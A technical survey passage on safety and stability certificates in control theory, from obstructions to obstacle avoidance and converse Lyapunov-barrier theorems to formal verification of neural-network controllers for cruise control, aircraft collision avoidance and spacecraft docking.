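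In Braun and Kellett's other example, the controller fails over an area, which is harder to accept than failure only on a line. They move the obstacle to (2, 0), so that a flat side faces away from the origin, and the constants become λ = 86,000 and κ = −1.4. W now has a local minimum behind the obstacle, at about (2.97, 0). The second derivative of the bowl in the sideways direction is 2, while the flat side of the spike contributes only about −0.03, so W rises on both sides of this point. W also has saddles near the far corners of the obstacle, at about (2.95, 0.90) and (2.95, −0.90), where it is roughly 0.7 higher than at the minimum.

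Together these points enclose a pocket. A state that starts in the pocket with W below its value at the saddles, such as (3.05, 0.3), can't get out under any controller that keeps W from rising. Forward invariance makes sublevel sets useful for safety, but here it keeps the state away from its goal. Braun and Kellett found in simulation that trajectories from a region around the axis fail to reach the origin, although they warn that the steepness of W makes the numerical solution very sensitive.

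Safety filters, which correct a stabilising controller instead of merging two functions, can also produce unwanted rest points. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* is about this problem.

### Corners and memory

If continuity causes the problem, a discontinuous controller can avoid it. Braun and Kellett replace W with a function V that they call a complete control Lyapunov function. V is Lipschitz but may have corners, where it has no gradient, so they measure its decrease in a direction w with a Dini derivative, the lower limit of (V(x + tw) − V(x))/t as t falls to zero.

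One of their examples has dx/dt = u and a disc of radius 0.5 around (0, 2) as the obstacle. The obvious candidate puts a smooth hill over the disc:

max{x₁² + x₂², 40 − 25(x₁² + (x₂ − 2)²)}.

Behind the disc, at about (0, 3.10), the bowl and the hill are equally high and slope in opposite directions. Moving down lowers the bowl's value and raises the hill's, and moving up does the reverse, so no direction gives a decrease at a nonzero rate. The function is about 9.624 at this point and 9.614 at (0.1, 3.099), so Braun and Kellett's description of the point as a local minimum isn't quite right. Their conclusion still holds because the definition requires a decrease at a nonzero rate.

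Replacing the hill by a pyramid solves this:

max{x₁² + x₂², 40 − 25(|x₁| + |x₂ − 2|)}.

The critical point is now at about (0, 3.19), on an edge of the pyramid. In the direction (1, −0.5) the bowl falls at a rate of about 3.2 and the pyramid at 12.5. The mirror-image direction (−1, −0.5) works equally well, and the controller becomes discontinuous where it has to pick one of the two.

The pyramid also has to suit the system. For dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + u and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u, with the input limited to 5|x|, no allowed input leads downhill from some states to the upper left of the obstacle. Changing |x₁| to 2|x₁| in the formula narrows the pyramid, so that some allowed input does lead downhill from those states. Braun and Kellett leave open whether such a function exists whenever the task is possible.

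If a controller simply jumps between two ways around an obstacle at a dividing line, measurement noise can make it switch repeatedly near that line. Braun, Kellett and Zaccarian address this in *Unsafe Point Avoidance in Linear State Feedback* by giving the controller a memory. They consider dx/dt = Ax + Bu with a single unsafe point p and an existing linear controller that stabilises the origin. They surround p with two eye-shaped shells, one inside the other. A variable q is 0 while the existing controller is in charge. When the state enters the inner shell, q becomes 1 or −1, which commits the controller to sliding the state over or under the eye. q returns to 0 only when the state has left the outer shell. The gap between the shells prevents rapid switching.

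The method requires Ap and B to be linearly independent, so that no constant input can hold the state at p. Near p, the state then drifts in a fixed direction whatever the input, so it can't get stuck. The method makes the origin globally stable, guarantees a clearance around p, and leaves the original controller unchanged outside a ball that can be as small as desired. The loop argument no longer applies because two neighbouring starts can end up with different values of q, which breaks the loop.

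### Counting holes

*Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) uses the Euler characteristic χ to extend the obstruction to other systems and other goals. For a region in the plane divided into points, edges and faces, χ is the number of points minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. A disc can be divided into one point, one edge and one face, so χ = 1. Each hole lowers χ by one, so a ring has χ = 0.

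An asymptotically stable set has the same Euler characteristic (χ) as its basin of attraction, the set of all starts that converge to it. The origin is a single point, with χ = 1, and a large disc with one obstacle removed has χ = 0, so the origin's basin can't be the whole safe region. More generally, if every trajectory from a bounded region immediately enters the region's interior, the largest attractor in the region has the same χ as the region. For the circling controller described earlier, this attractor is the circle. For a smooth controller with one saddle behind the obstacle, it consists of the origin, the saddle and the two trajectories that run from the saddle to the origin, one on each side of the obstacle. Together they form a closed curve around the obstacle, which also has χ = 0. With n obstacles and only simple rest points, such a controller must have at least n saddles, because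 the rest points' contributions must add up to 1 − n and each saddle contributes −1.

For vehicles that cannot move in every direction, even safety alone can be out of reach. Kvalheim and Koditschek consider a wheeled robot of the kind known as a unicycle, with position (x₁, x₂), heading θ, speed u and turning rate v:

- dx₁/dt = u cos θ
- dx₂/dt = u sin θ
- dθ/dt = v

The robot has to film an experiment at the origin. It must stay within a set range of distances from the origin, point its camera within 90 degrees of the direction to the origin, and avoid n ≥ 1 obstacles. Turning the robot on the spot to face the origin deforms its set of safe states into a ring with n further holes, which has Euler characteristic χ = −n.

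Suppose a continuous controller makes all trajectories on the boundary of this set move strictly inwards. If we subtract a tiny sideways drift from the robot's velocity, the resulting velocity still points inwards on the boundary. Because the set is bounded and has nonzero Euler characteristic χ, the Poincaré–Hopf theorem implies that this resulting velocity is zero somewhere in the set. At that state the robot's velocity would equal the sideways drift, which its wheels don't allow. So no such controller exists, and there is no point in searching for a barrier function with a strict condition on the boundary.

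A robot that stands still satisfies the plain safety specification forever. The theorem excludes only controllers that satisfy it strictly, by driving the state away from the boundary. An engineer would want such a controller if a small disturbance might push the robot over the boundary. Discontinuous or time-varying controllers remain possible.

### Converse theorems on a smaller domain

The conditions of Romdlony and Jayawardhana also rule out tasks that are easy. Consider dx/dt = −x with the half-plane x₁ ≥ 1 as the unsafe set. Every trajectory from a safe state runs straight to the origin and stays safe, but no W meets the conditions. Meng, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* that the condition on closures forces W to be zero on the entire boundary of the unsafe set. Here the boundary is an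 infinite line, but W must also grow without limit along it. Mestres and Cortés (2024) therefore list an unbounded safe set as an obstacle to such a function in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, alongside a bounded piece of the unsafe set.

Meng and colleagues drop the demand that the function exist on the whole space. Let A be the closed and bounded set where trajectories should settle, I the set of starts, and U a closed unsafe set that does not meet A. The system is dx/dt = f(x) + d, where d is any disturbance of size at most δ. Their main theorem states that the following are equivalent:

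- A is asymptotically stable, every trajectory from I converges to it, and none enters U, whatever the disturbance does within its limit;
- there are an open set D, containing A and I but no state of U, and a smooth function V on D that is zero exactly on A, grows without limit towards the edge of D and towards infinity, and satisfies ∇V · (f(x) + d) ≤ −V for all permitted d.

For the half-plane, with A the origin and no disturbance, we can write such a function down. Let D be the states with x₁ < 1 and take V = |x|²/(1 − x₁). Differentiating along dx/dt = −x gives

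dV/dt = −V · (2 − x₁)/(1 − x₁) = −V − V/(1 − x₁) ≤ −V.

V also grows without limit as x₁ approaches 1 and as |x| goes to infinity within D, so all the conditions hold.

Such a function proves the specification because its sublevel sets keep trajectories in D, away from U, and its decrease brings them to A. To prove the converse, Meng and colleagues take D to be the set of all states from which the specification holds. They show that this set is open and forward invariant, then adapt a classical theorem that constructs a Lyapunov function from the trajectories of a stable system.

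This is consistent with Braun and Kellett. With a bounded obstacle and a continuous controller, D excludes the starting states that never reach the goal, and V becomes infinite at the edge of that excluded set as well as around the obstacle. The theorem applies to a closed loop and the starting states from which it succeeds, which need not include every state outside the obstacle.

Mestres and Cortés object that a function that tends to infinity at the boundary of the safe set is of little use for designing a controller, because the controller would be undefined there. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) address this objection in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* for a closed and bounded safe set C with the origin in its interior. They start from a control Lyapunov function V and a control barrier function h, which is nonnegative exactly on C. The two are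 strictly compatible if, at every boundary state, a single input makes V decrease and h increase. Under mild conditions near the origin, a strictly compatible pair exists exactly when there is a single continuously differentiable Lyapunov function W with W ≤ 1 on C and W = 1 on its boundary.

Rescaling V, which is now a Lyapunov function for a controller built from the pair, gives W. For a state x, let y be the point where the trajectory through x crosses the boundary of C, going backwards in time if x lies inside. Then W(x) = V(x)/V(y). For example, take dx/dt = −x with C = [−2, 1]. The function V = x²/2 is symmetric, so none of its sublevel sets equals C. Trajectories on the right cross the boundary at 1 and those on the left at −2, so W is x² for x ≥ 0 and x²/4 for x < 0. Both halves have slope zero at the origin, so W is continuously differentiable.

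The result also shows that when no single function exists, every pair of V and h conflicts at some boundary state. For example, suppose dx/dt = u, V = |x|², and the obstacle is the disc of radius 0.8 around (2, 0). At (2.8, 0), lowering V requires moving left, but getting away from the obstacle requires moving right. Choosing a different V can move the conflict, but Mestres and Cortés report that no strictly compatible pair exists if the unsafe set has a bounded piece. They also give an example in which a control Lyapunov function and a control barrier function both exist but no strictly compatible pair does.

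### Certificates need a margin

Meng and colleagues prove that if a reach-avoid-stay specification holds for all disturbances up to δ, a certificate exists for every limit δ′ smaller than δ, but one may not exist for δ itself. Their example is dx/dt = −x + x² + d with |d| ≤ 0.25. Trajectories start between −1 and −0.9, states from 0.6 upwards are unsafe, and the goal is the interval from −0.25 to 0.5.

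The specification holds. Even with the least favourable disturbance, d = −0.25, the state moves right and reaches −0.25 within about 1.8 time units. It can't go back below −0.25, because dx/dt is at least 0.0625 there. The strongest disturbance to the right, d = 0.25, gives dx/dt = x² − x + 0.25 = (x − 0.5)². This is zero at 0.5, so the state approaches 0.5 but never passes it.

Suppose a certificate exists for δ = 0.25. From any state in the goal, some disturbance takes the trajectory towards 0.5, so the set A must contain 0.5. The domain D is open, so it must also contain states slightly above 0.5. But from 0.5 + ε, the disturbance d = 0.25 moves the state right at a speed of at least ε², through the unsafe set and off to infinity. The certificate would have to prove that this can't happen, so no certificate exists for δ = 0.25.

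If we lower the limit on the disturbance to 0.24, the strongest push to the right becomes x² − x + 0.24 = (x − 0.4)(x − 0.6). This is negative between 0.4 and 0.6, so a state slightly above 0.5 drifts back, and a certificate exists. At 0.25, the specification was true but had no margin for a larger disturbance, while a smooth function with a strict decrease always leaves some margin.

Barrier certificates have the same limitation. The system dx/dt = −x, starting at x = 1 with the single state 0 as the unsafe set, is safe because the state approaches 0 but never reaches it. A barrier certificate would have to be positive at 0 and, because it is continuous, at all states close to 0. But it must also be at most zero along the trajectory, which passes through those states, so no certificate exists. The system is not robustly safe, because an arbitrarily small disturbance could push the state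 into 0.

*Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) proves that a barrier certificate exists if the system is robustly safe, the closures of the initial and unsafe sets are disjoint, and the set of safe states is bounded. The most general earlier result also assumed robustness and covered only Morse–Smale systems, whose long-term behaviour is especially regular. Mestres and Cortés describe another early theorem that requires a function that strictly increases along every trajectory. This excludes any system with a periodic trajectory, since the function would have to return to its original value after one period.

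Boundedness helps even more when the system's controller has not yet been chosen. If the safe set is closed and bounded, some locally Lipschitz controller keeps it forward invariant, and the function h that describes it has a nonzero gradient on the boundary, then h is a control barrier function. Mestres and Cortés show that for unbounded safe sets, whether h is a control barrier function can depend on which h one chooses. They also weaken the definition of a control barrier function enough that every safe set has one.

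### What "cannot be certified by a Lyapunov function" means

The phrase can describe very different situations. In the previous section's example with the limit at x₁ = 4, it was true only of quadratic functions, and a more flexible function succeeded. In the example of the point and the obstacle, no function can prove that a continuous controller reaches the goal from every starting state, because no continuous controller does. The remedy is to change the controller or give up some starting states. For the disturbance of exactly 0.25, the claim is true but has no margin, and a slightly weaker claim has a certificate. A Lyapunov function in the strict sense is the wrong kind of object only for safety without an attractor, such as keeping the car in its lane, for which a barrier certificate is appropriate.

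An engineer can't use the converse theorems to determine which of these situations applies, because the theorems construct nothing usable. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation: their V is defined on the set of all states from which the specification holds, and someone who knew that set would no longer need the certificate. Constructing the W of Quartz and colleagues requires knowing where each trajectory crosses the boundary, which means solving the equation that Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid solving. The theorems also don't limit the degree of the polynomial or the size of the network that might be needed to represent the function.

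When the search for a certificate fails, simulation can be more informative than trying a larger template. If a trajectory that starts behind the obstacle comes to rest there, it is a counterexample to the specification, and no template, however large, will yield a certificate.

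## Cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance

A car with adaptive cruise control must never hit the car ahead, and an aircraft with a collision avoidance system must never come too close to another aircraft. Both are pure safety specifications without a time limit, and convergence to a rest point is the wrong property to prove for either.

In cruise control, let p be the gap to the car ahead, w the closing speed, and b the braking, which is negative when the car accelerates. If the car ahead keeps a constant speed, then dp/dt = −w and dw/dt = −b. The policy b = 0.3w − 0.09(p − 5) makes a gap of 5 m at equal speeds globally exponentially stable. But if the car starts 40 m behind at equal speeds, it overshoots this target by about 5.7 m. The computed gap after 12 seconds is −0.7 m, which means the cars have already collided. A car that keeps falling further behind is safe, even though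 its gap never settles. Two aircraft on crossing courses approach each other and then separate for good, so their relative position has no rest point.

In practice, different specialists help to write the two kinds of requirement (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*).

### The gap a car needs

Let bₘ be the hardest available braking. Full braking takes w/bₘ seconds to bring the closing speed to zero, and the gap shrinks by w²/(2bₘ) in that time. With bₘ = 5 m/s² and a closing speed of 10 m/s, this is 10 m. The gap must therefore satisfy

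p > w²/(2bₘ).

Full braking preserves this inequality. The derivative of 2bₘp − w² is −2w(bₘ − b), which is zero when b = bₘ, so the difference stays positive and p cannot reach zero. With weaker braking, the difference shrinks for as long as the cars are closing. If the controller makes a decision at least every T seconds, it may choose b only if the inequality will still hold after T seconds:

p − Tw + T²b/2 > (w − Tb)²/(2bₘ).

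With T = 0.1 s, a closing speed of 10 m/s, and 5 m/s² as the limit for both braking and acceleration, the controller's options depend on the gap:

- at 10 m or less, even full braking cannot prevent contact, so the condition asks nothing of the controller;
- at 10.5 m, it must brake at more than about 2.5 m/s²;
- at 12 m, it may accelerate, but at less than about 4.8 m/s²;
- above 12.05 m, it may do anything.

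If the car brakes so hard that the gap starts to widen before the next decision, the gap is smallest at some point between the two decisions, so p − w²/(2b) must also be positive. Full braking is always allowed.

This is the worked example in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), which prints the first inequality with ≥. But when the two sides are equal, full braking closes the gap to exactly zero, so safety requires >. Because the inequality contains w², it also excludes some harmless states in which the gap is short but the car ahead is pulling away quickly.

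### From a proof about cars to a question about a network

A control envelope specifies which outputs are allowed in each state, but not which one to use. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, transfers a safety proof for an envelope to a neural network in four steps.

1. Someone writes the envelope and the car's motion as a program in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations. Such a program can assign a value, pick one arbitrarily, test a condition, follow a differential equation for a while, and repeat. The safety claim is: start condition → [(envelope; motion)*] p > 0. The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that p > 0 holds after every possible run.
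2. They prove the claim in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for this logic. The proof is by induction. The invariant, here p > w²/(2bₘ), holds at the start, each round of deciding and driving preserves it, and it implies p > 0. This covers a trip of any length.
3. A technique called ModelPlex derives from the envelope a formula that relates each state to its permitted outputs. For cruise control, this is essentially the condition on b above, and it contains no differential equations.
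4. A neural-network verifier searches the invariant for a state in which the network's output violates the formula. If there is none, the network is safe in the closed loop.

To justify the last step, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a program in the logic, one that picks an output arbitrarily and then tests whether the network would have produced it. If the verifier finds no violation, the envelope allows everything this program does within the invariant, so the envelope's safety proof applies to the program. The theorem prover does not need to analyse the network's weights, and engineers can reuse the envelope's proof each time they retrain the network.

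The guarantee covers only runs that stay within a set range of inputs. Networks are trained on a limited range, so the method lets engineers add a test to the motion model that discards every run leaving it. Teuber and colleagues verify their cruise-control networks for gaps of up to 100, so the theorem does not cover a car that falls further behind than that and later catches up.

### Polynomial conditions and linear tools

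Existing verifiers are designed for linear conditions. These suffice for the simplest example in Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, where a car at position p > 0 sets its velocity v and the network must ensure that p + Tv > 0. The cruise-control conditions contain squares and products, joined in complicated combinations of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic, an algorithm that breaks such a problem into pieces that a linear tool can handle.

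Mosaic first adds linear approximations to each polynomial condition. For example, if bₘ is 100 and w lies between 0 and 100, then w²/(2bₘ) is at most 50, and at most 12.5 when w ≤ 50. So a gap of 50 is always enough, and a gap of 12.5 is enough at the lower speeds. The algorithm keeps the exact condition for later.

Next, Mosaic divides the states into non-overlapping tiles. Each linear condition on the state is either true throughout a tile or false throughout it, which leaves one ordinary verification problem per tile. The verifier therefore doesn't have to analyse the same states again for each combination of output conditions. In one aircraft problem, expanding the formula directly could produce up to 39 trillion combinations, whereas Mosaic produced about 19,000 problems.

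Some of the violations the verifier finds are artefacts of the approximation. To identify them, Mosaic takes the whole linear region of the network around a violation, replaces the network there with a single linear formula, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the exact polynomial condition fails anywhere in the region. The difficulty of this check depends on the number of inputs and the conditions, but not on the size of the network.

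Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks and polynomial conditions on bounded ranges, meaning that it reports "unsafe" exactly when some state in the given range violates the condition. The theorem covers only whether the network satisfies the condition, so a violation shows that the network has left the envelope, which doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. In the worst case, Mosaic's running time grows exponentially with the number of units and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs.

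### Results for cars, aircraft and a zeppelin

For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues trained one network with two layers of 64 units and another with four. They set bₘ = 100 and T = 0.1 without giving units. In metres and seconds, this bₘ would mean braking at ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the model is a benchmark rather than a realistic road car. Their tool, N³V, took between 47 seconds and five minutes per analysis. The larger network produced unsafe outputs for about 3% of its inputs. One simulated crash followed a wrong output at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, although full braking at that speed needs a gap of only 3.1.

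They then retrained this network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions with counterexamples. The final network passed the check everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over. The check took 124 seconds.

For comparison with N³V, four tools that track the possible states of the closed loop over a limited time were run on 0.009% of the state space. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR gave no answer in any of the configurations tried. The comparison favored N³V because it started from an invariant that people had already found and proved, while the other tools had to work from the equations of motion. General-purpose solvers that received the same condition as N³V, with the whole network written out as a formula, also ran out of memory, hit the 12-hour limit or returned "unknown".

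The aircraft study uses networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with six layers of 45 units. Each network selects one of nine advisories to the pilot, such as "do not climb", and that advisory determines which network is used next. The envelope comes from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues. The table gives Teuber and colleagues' results for an intruder in level flight.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
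| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

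In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network's advisory changes to a descent. Six seconds later, the aircraft have a near mid-air collision, meaning they are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

The two "safe" results do not show that the system is safe, because the next advisory can switch control to one of the unsafe networks. The analysis also omits the advisory "clear of conflict", so it would not detect a network that wrongly gives no alert. Even the two safe networks have counterexamples when the intruder climbs or descends.

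In a third study, a zeppelin must avoid obstacles in gusty wind. The trained controller flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe outputs in large parts of the input space. Training had used uniformly random gusts, and the controller failed only under particular gust sequences that almost never occur by chance. Teuber and colleagues remark that the bottleneck for further case studies is a shortage of networks that are actually safe.

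### When the car ahead can brake

The cruise-control model assumes that the car ahead never changes speed. Prebet and colleagues drop this assumption, so the invariant must compare where the two cars would stop. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s, the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², and the car behind can rely on only 5 m/s². The car ahead needs 56.25 m to stop and the car behind needs 90 m, so the gap must exceed 33.75 m. The earlier invariant would allow any gap in this case, because the closing speed is zero. KeYmaera X checks the new safety proof in about 15 seconds.

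Prebet and colleagues trained a network in highway-env, a public driving simulator. N³V (also called NCubeV) found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. The simulator's cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond.

The second attempt used a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, and other cars that started an emergency stop with 15% probability at each control step. This network completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 regions, and simulations from them ended in 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

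In 221 of the simulations, the car crashed even when it braked fully, although the proof rules this out. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps, and the crashes disappeared with finer steps. The simulator also departed from its written specification. In its default setting, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 accelerates to 15 when told to brake. The proof does not cover this behaviour.

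### Checking the network alone

Most verification work on collision avoidance has a narrower scope. ACAS Xu issues turn advisories for unmanned aircraft from a very large table that its designers computed in advance. Researchers later compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 units. These networks became a standard test for verifiers, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes 186 problems based on them.

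A typical property is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This property is open-loop because it concerns a single pass through the network. A network can satisfy it and still turn too late, turn into the intruder's path, or reverse the turn a second later. Closed-loop verification includes how the aircraft moves and what the network advises next. VerSAILLE also checks an open-loop property, but it derives that property from a proven invariant, so verifying the property establishes closed-loop safety.

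In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove closed-loop safety for the ACAS Xu networks. They generously assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. To simplify the analysis, they rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so the analysis only has to run the network on finitely many inputs. This avoids the numerical rounding errors that can make other verifiers unsound.

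The algorithm works backwards from collisions. It divides the collision states into about 1.27 million sets. For each set, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the grid cells in which the network would have given the advisory needed for that move. It repeats these steps until no cell remains or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision.

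The search usually took less than a minute to find a starting state that led to a collision. When Bak and Tran replayed such starts without the rounding, the original networks also let the aircraft collide. In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. Designers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the number of collisions over many simulated encounters, but a system can pass that test and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

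Random simulation was much worse than the backward search at finding collisions. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, and 0.07 per batch when the aircraft started at different altitudes. Across 150 million encounters at equal altitude, random simulation found no collisions in which the aircraft's own speed was above 452 ft/s, while the backward search found one at about 882 ft/s.

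Bak and Tran obtained a proof for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the system with rounding, not to the original networks. It also checks for collisions only once a second, so it could miss one between checks: two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 1,200 ft/s, cross the 1,000-ft danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran explain how to extend the analysis to continuous time.

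These results concern research prototypes, not equipment in service. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes two related sets of networks, one for vertical avoidance, as proof-of-concept implementations inspired by early versions of the system. Open-loop work on ACAS Xu continues with *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), which bounds the probability that a network picks "clear of conflict" where one of the standard properties forbids it. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, cites VerSAILLE as a way to connect such open-loop tools to closed-loop guarantees.

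### Where the envelope comes from

VerSAILLE needs an envelope already proved safe. Cruise control and collision avoidance have one because people have studied them for years. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a system without one. The researchers wanted a guarantee for unlimited time, but the drone's motion was too complex for tools such as KeYmaera X, so they settled for two weaker tasks, one that left out the motion of the overall system and another with a time limit.

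Two recent projects try to automate this step. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) treats control as a game between the controller and a hostile environment and computes the controller's safe moves. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to propose the strategy. The model is asked for simple strategies and may assume special starting conditions, such as a particular equilibrium, as long as it states them. The resulting strategy may be safe for only a few of the starting states an engineer needs it to cover.

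## Docking a spacecraft with a trained controller

The cars and aircraft in the last section only had to avoid unsafe states, but a docking spacecraft must also reach its target. Nobody has proved an invariant for the spacecraft in advance, so a computer must find the certificate as well as check it.

### The docking task

Ravaioli and colleagues published a two-dimensional docking task in 2022, in a set of reinforcement-learning benchmarks for aerospace. One spacecraft, the chief, orbits passively, and a second, the deputy, has to dock with it. The coordinates move with the chief, which stays at the origin. The deputy's state x consists of its position p = (p₁, p₂) in metres and its velocity v = (v₁, v₂) in metres per second. Its inputs are two thrusts, F₁ and F₂, each between −1 and 1 newton. The motion follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation for two objects on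 nearby orbits:

- dv₁/dt = 2n·v₂ + 3n²·p₁ + F₁/m
- dv₂/dt = −2n·v₁ + F₂/m

The mass m is 12 kg, and n is 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit every 102 minutes. Within ten metres of the chief, the terms containing n are less than 1% of the acceleration from full thrust, so the deputy moves almost as if only its thrusters acted on it.

The deputy must keep to a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

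|v| ≤ 0.2 + 2n|p|.

The speed limit is 0.51 m/s at a distance of 150 m from the chief, 0.22 m/s at 10 m and 0.20 m/s at the chief. Near the chief, a spacecraft starting from rest at full thrust exceeds the limit in less than three seconds. Docking is a reach-avoid specification, in which the spacecraft must come within 0.5 m of the chief without entering the unsafe set, the states that exceed the speed limit. The specification doesn't constrain what happens after docking. The set of safe states has no hole, because we can shrink the velocity of any safe state to zero, and then its position, without meeting an unsafe state. The loop argument about obstacles therefore doesn't rule this task out.

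In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained controllers of several sizes and simulated each from 4,000 random starts, with the spacecraft at rest and up to 10 m away in each coordinate. Almost all of the controllers learned to dock, but how often they kept to the speed limit varied erratically with their size. A network with two layers of 32 units kept to it in 5% of the trials, one with two layers of 64 in all of them, and one with two layers of 200 in 92%.

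Mandal and colleagues chose two layers of 20 rectified units for the proofs because small networks are easier to verify. The benchmark's original controller had 256 tanh units per layer, started 150 m from the chief, and received the deputy's speed and the current speed limit as inputs. They removed these two inputs, which depend nonlinearly on the state, and began training 5 m from the chief. They also rewarded the deputy for reducing |p₁| + |p₂| instead of the straight-line distance.

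Their verifier, Marabou, needs a piecewise linear problem. If the thrust stays constant during a step, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrust. The docking region and the speed limit are not piecewise linear, because both involve vector lengths. Mandal and colleagues replace the docking circle with a square inside it, with sides of 0.7 m. In the speed limit, they replace each length with the vector's largest projection onto a fixed set of directions, and they round so that the verifier treats slightly too many states as unsafe. With 400 directions, the error is about 0.003%.

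The proof covers only the moments at which the controller acts. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), which applies the same equations to a linear controller with a learned correction, uses the benchmark's one-second interval between control actions. At that interval, the deputy's speed under constant thrust peaks almost exactly at the start or end of a step, so it would exceed the speed limit between those moments by less than a millimetre per second, if at all.

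### Conditions for avoiding and arriving

For a controller that acts in steps, a reach-avoid certificate is a function V with constants β < α, ε > 0 and γ such that

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state;
- V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β;
- V(x) ≥ γ at every state.

If a trajectory from a starting state has not reached the goal before step k, then V(x(k)) ≤ β − kε, because V is at most β at the start and each step from a state outside the goal lowers it by at least ε. The trajectory therefore has V ≤ β < α up to and including its arrival, so it cannot be in the unsafe set during that time. V(x(k)) is also at least γ, so k ≤ (β − γ)/ε, and the trajectory reaches the goal within that many steps.

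Without the lower bound γ, V could fall at every step without the craft ever reaching its goal. This would happen, for example, if V were minus the distance to the goal and the craft flew away forever. A network that computes V in floating-point arithmetic has only finitely many possible outputs, so such a bound always exists.

For example, suppose a craft moves along a line and each step reduces its distance d to the dock by 10%. It starts at d ≤ 10, the goal is d ≤ 0.5, and d ≥ 11 is unsafe. The function V = d is a certificate with β = 10, α = 11, γ = 0 and ε = 0.05, since a tenth of any distance above 0.5 is more than 0.05. This gives a bound of 10/0.05 = 200 steps, but from d = 10 the craft needs only 29. The function V = ln max(d, 0.45) gives a tighter bound. It falls by ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 at every step from outside the goal, and it lies between ln 0.45 ≈ −0.80 and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 at the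 distances that occur. The bound becomes 3.10/0.105 ≈ 29.4, so the craft arrives within 29 steps, exactly the number it needs from d = 10.

Mandal and colleagues use β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷. If their V never falls below −10, the value they assign to the goal, the theorem guarantees that the deputy arrives within about 110 million steps, or three and a half years at one step a second. Simulated dockings typically take 50 to 60 steps, so this bound is too loose to show that the deputy arrives in a useful time.

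The task definition requires the deputy to avoid the unsafe set forever, but the conditions do not restrict what happens in the step after arrival. This is harmless for docking, since the manoeuvre ends on arrival.

Like a Lyapunov function, V decreases along trajectories, and its sublevel set at β contains every trajectory until it reaches the goal. But V doesn't need a rest point. It can behave in any way inside the goal, and where it exceeds β, it only has to satisfy the bounds. It doesn't have to be continuous, because the proof compares only its values at successive steps. However, V has to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones and decrease by at least a fixed amount at each step, while a Lyapunov function may decrease by less and less as the state nears the rest point. A Lyapunov function can still serve as V if the goal contains a ball around the rest point. If the function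 and the closed loop are continuous, then on a closed and bounded sublevel set without unsafe states, the decrease outside the ball has a positive minimum, which can be used as ε.

### The learn-and-check loop

Mandal and colleagues represent V by a network with two layers of 30 rectified units and search for it with a loop similar to that of Edwards and colleagues:

1. Train a controller by reinforcement learning.
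2. Sample states, and train V and the controller together until every sample meets the conditions with some margin.
3. Ask the verifier for any state that violates a condition.
4. If it finds one, add points near that state to the samples and return to step 2. If it proves that none exists, stop.

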